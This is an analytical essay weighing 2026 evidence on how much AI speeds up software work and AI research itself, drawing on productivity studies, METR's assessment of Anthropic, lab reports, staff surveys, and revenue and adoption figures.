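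The sample is also unusual. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, and roughly two-thirds of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were in their own repositories, where they could merge anything. Hua reran the suspension analysis on all of these developers' pull requests, including those that didn't name a model, and again found a small effect, +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But this analysis includes work done without Fable 5, which dilutes the effect.

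### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests and the logs of the company's AI tools.

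The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 2.09 times as many, 44.3, in April 2026. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026.

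The later growth is less certain than the initial jump, because productive developers also accumulate AI use faster. The estimated average effect of adoption also depends on the statistical method. The simplest method gives a 42% increase, which falls to 22% after allowing for company-wide monthly changes. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted AI give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the range of estimates shows how hard it is to separate AI's effect from everything else that was changing at the company.

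The share of pull requests that got merged fell from 91% to 85% over the same period. A study that used Hua's main measure would therefore have found a small decline at a company where output per developer had doubled. This shows that the share merged is a poor substitute for the amount of work done, though it doesn't show that Hua missed a doubling.

Engineers can easily inflate a count of pull requests once a manager sets a target for it. Splitting their work into smaller pieces would have made pull requests shorter, but the median grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. However, AI can write longer code without achieving more. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes both grew faster than total pull requests, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes were for old bugs or for new ones introduced by AI.

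Code review changed more than the target showed. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers reversed merged changes didn't rise, which suggests that obvious failures didn't become more common but doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

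The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. Michels and colleagues had conjectured such a difference between new and mature code. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason.

This company was a favourable setting for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and a public target. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7.

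### Cursor in open-source projects

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), found much less lasting benefit outside companies. It used Cursor's configuration files to identify 806 GitHub projects that had adopted the tool, matched these with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it, and compared how the two groups changed.

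Adoption increased the number of lines added per month by 28.6% on average, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 58%. Commits rose by only 2.6%, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the gain came in the first two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and a measure of code complexity rose by 42%, and those increases lasted.

More complex code slows later work, but the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel the gain. They think many developers also lost enthusiasm and stopped using Cursor. Projects continued to produce more in months when someone was still adjusting the Cursor settings, a likely sign of active use.

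The comparison measures what Cursor, with models from 2024 and 2025, added to any AI tools developers already used. It doesn't measure the effect of AI against no AI, because developers in either group could have been using Copilot or a chatbot. A configuration file also shows only that someone on the project tried Cursor.

According to LeadDev, a University of Chicago study found that organizations merged 39% more pull requests when Cursor's agent was their default, and that the rate of reverted changes did not rise.

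### Which output to count

Michels and colleagues say that studies of AI coding disagree partly because output volume is confused with productivity. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show how much the results can depend on which output is measured. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, while interactive agents write and edit code under a developer's supervision.

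| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents would appear to make developers more than eight times as productive if output were measured in lines of code, but only a fifth more productive if it were measured in releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use. The releases row covers far fewer developers because releases are rare, but the gains shrink down the table for both kinds of tool.

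These figures average each person's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who did little before. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although total output rose by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

Adopting any new tool may coincide with a burst of work. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro subscribers showed no lasting increase in commits, but people who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, showed a lasting increase of about 23%. A burst of that size could account for some of the AI effect but not most of it.

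The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them.

### Time saved, estimated from transcripts

Transcripts of coding sessions record the work itself. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR measured the time actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by the time spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

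METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their day. If someone spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of 8, so the speedup for the whole day is a factor of 2.5.

People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests, one staff member judged that such work made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. An optional tool that would have taken ten hours to build by hand adds ten hours to the estimate, even if it was worth only one hour of work.

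The time estimates are also rough. METR compared the language model's estimates with 34 human estimates. They typically differed by up to a factor of two or three, and the model's were usually longer. When staff estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts.

The person with the largest factor usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. METR's randomized trials had developers work on one task at a time, so their results may not include gains from running agents in parallel. But the extra tasks people complete this way may be the least important.

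### Having AI and having a better AI

Most of these studies compare people who use an AI tool with people who don't, or with the same people before they started. Even if their results are right, they don't necessarily show that a newer model helps more than an older one. Hua's study has the opposite limitation. Everyone in it had a capable coding agent throughout, so a null result there is not evidence about whether coding agents raise output.

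The company study couldn't separate the effect of new models from the effect of engineers using AI more. Three major Claude models came out during the period, each while the engineers were rapidly increasing their use of AI. When He's team added an invented release to the analysis in August 2025, a month without a real one, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did.

The main evidence that better models increase output comes from Demirer and colleagues. They followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch in early 2025, so that new arrivals couldn't change the average. The increase in their commits levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study, showed no similar rise.

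That suggests the model mattered, but the data end in December, only a few weeks after the release. Claude Code was also changing, and a burst of experiments with the new model would look the same at first. Commit counts also don't measure how much finished software people produce.

Two other studies that Hua cites found benefits from better models. In one, contributions to open-source Python packages rose after an upgrade to Copilot in June 2022. The other gave people set tasks in consulting, data analysis and management, and found that each year of model progress cut the time they needed by about 8%. That reduction is small compared with the growth in time horizons, which increase tenfold in a year.

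Hua suspects that the 2026 upgrades made so little difference because developers were mostly giving agents tasks that the older models could already do. If so, the benefit of a better model would appear only as people learned to trust it with harder work. Hua's one-week windows are too short to show this, but a study lasting many months would also measure the effects of new tools and habits. A company could separate the model's effect from these by giving randomly chosen teams each new model several months late and having engineers from other teams judge the finished work.

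## Surveys and internal data from AI companies

If better models raise output anywhere, the effect should be visible at the companies that build them. Their researchers use the newest models heavily, often before the public can, and much of their work is programming, which the models do well. The companies also track how fast their own models improve, which matters more to them than pull requests.

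But they mostly measure that improvement with benchmarks, which makes the evidence partly circular. Suppose AI agents became very good at writing practice problems like those in the ECI, and a company trained its next model on them. The model's score would jump, and the company could truthfully report that AI had sped up its progress on the index, even if the model was no better at anything else. Data of this kind can show that AI is speeding up progress on benchmarks, but not that this progress makes models more useful.

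### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at a company's data is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team spent about 11 weeks at the company, until 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

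The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to try those models nor received access to them. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for data.

METR's main estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that earlier period came after the first reasoning models were released, so this speed-up is in addition to the one that Epoch AI found in its acceleration test.

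The estimate depends a good deal on how METR did the analysis:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Same, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Same, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval includes only the uncertainty in each model's score. Assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks matter more, because they determine how many points a gain on hard tasks is worth. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

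METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is right, part of the 1.9 would reflect a correction to those scores rather than real improvement.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of growth. A single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old pace, could explain the public models alone, but Mowshowitz argues that it can't explain the newer internal models. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow just before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

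Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate. METR drew on evidence besides the AECI, most of which Anthropic kept out of the public version.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

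Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious rival explanation, didn't cause the speed-up. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI.

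The 80% is a subjective estimate, and there is little public evidence for it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

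Progress may also have become easier for reasons unrelated to whether people or AI do the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which let the same research effort produce larger gains. Davidson still thinks AI's contribution to research has grown quickly.

METR may have had good answers to these objections, but readers can't check them. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project and saw only the public version.) Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It warns that much of what it saw had several plausible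 interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Public evidence supports the speed-up on the AECI fairly well, but readers mostly have to trust METR about how much of it is due to AI.

### OpenAI's records of research tasks

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November update to its research, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. The tasks come from the actual work of OpenAI's researchers, so these figures are closer to field evidence than benchmark scores are.

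The success rate rose from 23% to 46%, which multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9. The odds therefore doubled roughly every four and a half months. That fits METR's time horizons, which imply that the odds double every 3.6 to 6 months, depending on the slope.

The level is much lower than on METR's chart. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours, their 50% horizon is about two and a half hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public models. Real research tasks probably depend more than METR's on unwritten knowledge of a company's systems, and OpenAI counts only work that needed no human help. Here again, evidence from real work supports the growth rate on METR's chart much better than the level.

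The match is limited evidence because it uses only two dates. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate rises without any change in the models if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, and it can fall while the models improve if researchers start assigning harder tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, describes using an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and leaving out sessions where the outcome was unclear. An AI judge greatly overstated recent progress on the Remote Labor Index, so it would be worth having human researchers check a sample of sessions. The report also found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

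How often AI agents succeed depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users, which makes the odds of success about 11 times higher for monitoring. A researcher who spends most of their time writing serving code may get little out of an agent that does well at monitoring.

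OpenAI's other figures mostly measure how much AI its staff use. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November update this had risen to $2,400. In August, the research organization's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers had much more computing power.

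None of these figures measures how much research as a whole has sped up, and OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep up with them. One reason is that the tasks agents do worst take up a growing share of people's time as other tasks get faster. High-level planning still made up a tiny part of what agents wrote in August.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. The news site Decrypt covered the report in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

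AI's share of the code is a poor guide to the pace of research. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written…* gives the share across Google as 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% after that. These figures count code that AI generated and people then reviewed. If a model writes what an engineer would have typed anyway, and the engineer spends the saved time checking it, the share rises without speeding up the research.

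DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements may not conflict. If new improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be a major factor in keeping progress steady instead of letting it slow down. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a run of quick releases, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. The interview gave no new index figures, so it's weaker evidence than the October report.

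### What staff say about their own uplift

Surveys inside the companies give far higher numbers than any of these reports. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff put the median gain in their output at a factor of 4, according to Kwa's (2026) note on researcher uplift at the company. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, respondents said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

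A person's speed and the company's pace of progress are different quantities, so a factor of 12 for one can go with a factor of 2 for the other. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed-up in research = (speed-up in labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, doubling the pace of research requires labour to be 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as fast.

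Cotra gets a much higher figure. Models improve through more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, the labour speed-up has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises this to about 10 because the remaining improvements get harder to find.

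Cotra notes that 10 is close to the poll's 12. But estimates of the speed-up needed to double progress range from 3.5 to 10, so either of Anthropic's staff surveys could seem to confirm that progress had doubled. The agreement would be stronger evidence if someone had chosen the formula before seeing the poll.

People may also answer a question about speed without thinking about which tasks AI led them to take on. To separate speed from value, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much faster AI made their tasks and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The answers can differ because people also use AI for optional work they would otherwise have skipped, as METR had seen in its own staff's transcripts.

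The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and, depending on how METR phrased the question, 1.4 to 2 for value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in its 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

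Self-reports could still give a useful growth rate if people exaggerated by the same factor each year. On one value question, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, an increase of about 54%. The longest time horizons went from about 1 hour to 12 hours over roughly the same year, so each doubling of the time horizon came with about 13% more self-reported value. METR's two developer trials suggested an 18% to 36% gain in speed per doubling.

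The survey is weak evidence of a trend, though, because respondents gave both answers in 2026 and had to remember what AI did for them a year before. METR also received replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed. Asking the same people again each year would be better, and METR plans to do so.

### The survey METR criticized

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to judge whether a model is dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet automate research and development, mainly because 16 employees had said it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found several problems with this argument.

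The main problem was the choice of answers. When employees were asked how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, the lowest answer they could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any number.

The survey's wording may also have lowered the answers. It told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a high risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five people whose initial answers implied a higher risk to clarify what they meant, but did not contact the others. METR saw no sign that anyone was pressured, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered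 the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a no.

METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, given how wrong developers had been about their own speed. That error made AI look more helpful than it was. The wording of Anthropic's survey would instead make AI look less capable, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

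METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research after months of public use. It recommended that Anthropic also track other evidence, such as algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. A company can measure this with text prediction instead of benchmark scores, which would avoid some of the circularity.

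### Whether the companies really disagree

OpenAI's figures don't contradict anyone's. They show that agents complete more tasks, which could happen with or without faster progress on new models.

The results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind do seem to conflict, because both measure the growth of an internal capability index. Part of the gap could come from differences between the indices, or from Anthropic's slow growth before late 2025. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's result give figures as low as 1.1 times, which would be hard to distinguish from DeepMind's steady trend.

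There are also reasons to think that AI has helped Anthropic more than Google. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that, according to a DeepMind employee who worked on training models, Google hadn't prioritized agentic coding while it was defending its search business against ChatGPT. If Google's agents were weaker, they would have sped up its researchers less. Most likely, the speed-ups at the two companies do differ, but by less than a comparison of "twice as fast" with "no speed-up" suggests.

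Public scores are of little help in checking companies' reports of speed-up from AI. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on the public ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1. That was the closest Google had been to the best models since February, so it was catching up despite having reported no speed-up from AI. More computing power can produce such gains, and DeepMind said it had done so. A fairer test would run every company's models, including unreleased ones, on the same benchmarks and date each model from when staff could first use it.

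Each company stands to gain from its answer. OpenAI had publicly set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its September report said it had done so. A steady trend at DeepMind reassures people worried about AI that improves itself. A company chief explaining a string of new models has reason to stress how well the research is going.

Anthropic has some reasons to report faster progress and others to report slower progress. Fast progress appeals to investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. Fast progress also supports the case that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for slowing the whole industry down. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached if progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause.

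In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company was already above 2 overall, though Anthropic considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold and said it was basing this on what it expected of future models.

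## Usage, revenue and adoption data

Revenue is an appealing check on test scores because AI companies can't choose what customers will pay, whereas they can choose which internal figures to publish. Customers who get nothing useful from a model can cancel, revenue has no maximum, and a developer can't train a model on sales the way it can train one on problems like those in a benchmark. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that by August 2026 the world was paying almost $10 billion a month for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

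Better models aren't the only thing that raises revenue, though. It can be broken down as

revenue = customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

A better model can increase all three terms. But advertising can add customers without any change to the model, a chip shortage can limit use, and a price war can cut revenue even as models improve.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's figures are the more reliable, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to file its accounts with the US securities regulator. Its revenue grew about 12.3-fold in a year, from $1,382 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Quarterly growth slowed during 2026, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth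 slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Most of the year's growth seems to have come from existing customers. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then. If that figure covers the whole customer base, new customers account for about a quarter of current revenue.

OpenAI is still private, so outsiders rely on company statements and leaks. These usually give a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies may extrapolate from a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI wouldn't explain its method. OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye.

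Epoch AI, where You and Bye work, adds the two companies' revenue together so that customers who move from one to the other don't count as growth. The combined annual run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized 7.5 in the first months of 2026.

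Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic records the full price the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share. This inflates Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's, but it distorts growth rates only if the proportion of sales made through cloud providers changes.

Revenue growth has slowed sharply since August. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Forlini, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November and had barely moved in two months. The combined total at the end of October was therefore about $131 billion, 25% more than three months earlier. At that pace, revenue would be 2.4 times as high after a year.

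### What else moves the totals

Price cuts may explain some of the slowdown. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price reductions on new models took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47% if customers had used the models just as much at the higher prices. Customers would probably have used them less, in which case the cuts lowered revenue by less than $600 million and may even have raised it.

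When demand exceeds computing capacity, revenue also depends partly on the supply of chips, and a new data centre can raise it without any improvement in the models. Anthropic was probably short of capacity in the third quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones.

Selling below cost could also inflate revenue. The Decoder attributes most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cash burn to training, so the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 isn't good evidence that it subsidizes its customers. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable donations, was 15% in the third quarter, so its sales growth doesn't depend on selling everything at a loss.

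Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together only partly corrects for customers moving between rivals. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database concentrates on firms that sell little besides AI, which excludes Google. If customers leave OpenAI for Gemini, the combined revenue falls even when total spending on AI is unchanged. You and Bye cite an outside estimate of $175 billion a year for the whole generative AI market in June 2026. A matching estimate for November would show how much of the autumn slowdown came from customers switching to other companies.

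### Users and firms

User numbers have grown far more slowly than revenue. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and about 1.2 billion in December, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had aimed for a billion by the end of 2025 but was still only approaching it in late July 2026, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026).

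Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. The number of paying users, now over 100 million, seems to have doubled since February, but the February count left out business plans. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a recipe and now has it draft legal contracts still counts as one weekly user, so the weekly count doesn't measure changes in what people use it for.

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share is higher among companies with at least 250 employees. It rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, according to six-survey averages calculated by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

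Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the survey's wording has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and after that about AI used in any business function. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the reported share jumped from about 10% to about 18% with this change. Since October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term doesn't seem to have distorted the answers much.

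Other sources give much higher adoption rates. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the sources count different things. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia.

| Source | Share using AI | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | 24.6% | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
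| Ramp, a spending platform, September 2026 | 55.9% | US businesses in its data that paid for AI that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Firms whose executives say they actively use AI |
| McKinsey survey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Respondents whose organization regularly uses AI somewhere |

The Census figure gives a two-person shop the same weight as a bank. Weighting by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32% for the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Some employees also use AI without their firm reporting it. Allen (2026) finds in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that in November 2025 about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work.

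All of these are percentages, so like benchmark scores they can't exceed 100%. A firm also counts as an adopter whether it uses AI for one email or for half its programming. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Adoption rates help estimate how far AI has spread, but they are weak evidence of how good it is.

### What people hand over

Conversation records come closer to measuring capability, because they show which tasks people think are worth giving to a model. OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sorted messages with automatic classifiers, without researchers reading them. By June 2025, about 73% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Writing made up about 40% of work messages, and programming made up about 4% of all messages.

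ChatGPT's consumer growth is therefore a poor test of METR's time horizons, which are based largely on programming. Anthropic's customers are a better match. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that computer and mathematical tasks make up about a third of conversations in the Claude app and nearly half of business use through its programming interface (API).

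The January 2026 report in that series estimated how success varies with the length of a task. Claude judged from each transcript whether the task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed without AI. On API tasks, the estimated success rate fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours. In the app, where people can correct the model as they go, it fell to 50% at about 19 hours.

These figures resemble time horizons, except that users chose the tasks, as in OpenAI's records of its researchers' agents. Users also split big jobs into smaller pieces, so success falls more slowly with length than it would on a fixed set of tasks. The fivefold gap between the app and the API shows how much these figures depend on the setting. If people give better models harder work, the length of the tasks they choose may be more useful to track over time than the success rate.

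### Revenue growth beside horizon growth

The table sets METR's latest estimate for the time horizon beside the commercial figures, with each growth rate converted to a yearly one.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's November 2026 estimate | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 12.3 times | 3.3 months |
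| OpenAI's run rate | August 2025 to August 2026 | 3.1 times | 7.4 months |
| Both companies' run rates | January to August 2026 | 7.5 times | 4.1 months |
| Both companies' run rates | End of July to end of October 2026 | 2.4 times | 9.4 months |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | February to December 2026 | 1.5 times | 22 months |
| US firms using AI | November 2025 to October 2026 | 1.5 times | 21 months |

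It would be easy to pick out Anthropic's revenue and announce that it confirms METR's trend. The match is a coincidence. If revenue R rises with the horizon h according to R ∝ h^k, then

k = ln(yearly growth in revenue)/ln(yearly growth in horizon)

The conversion rate k is 2.51/2.30, or about 1.1, for Anthropic and about 0.5 for OpenAI. For the two companies together, it was about 0.9 in the first months of 2026 and about 0.4 in the autumn. Because the combined rate roughly halved within a year, it can't be used to check a growth rate.

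There is no reason for k to be 1, or even to stay constant. The extra revenue from a longer horizon depends on how much work of that length customers have and what it costs them to check the results. An improvement that makes agents reliable enough for programming may add far more revenue than the previous doubling of the horizon. You and Bye suggest that this happened around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and earlier with ChatGPT, when OpenAI went from $28 million of revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023.

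Revenue can also grow without any improvement in the models. If the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 25%, while the model, its price and spending per adopting firm stay the same, revenue rises by 39%. For this reason, You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow.

If METR's time horizons kept doubling while total market spending stayed flat for a year, with steady prices and enough computing capacity, that would be strong evidence that METR's tasks no longer tracked what customers want. If horizons stalled and revenue growth then slowed, that would fit the view that progress in capability had been driving sales. Rising revenue during a stall would be harder to interpret, because people might still be finding uses for existing models.

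The autumn slowdown only partly meets the first condition. It has lasted a few months, prices were falling, and the total excludes Google's sales. The slowdown is still evidence against treating the 7.5-fold growth earlier in the year as proof that AI was becoming useful at that rate.

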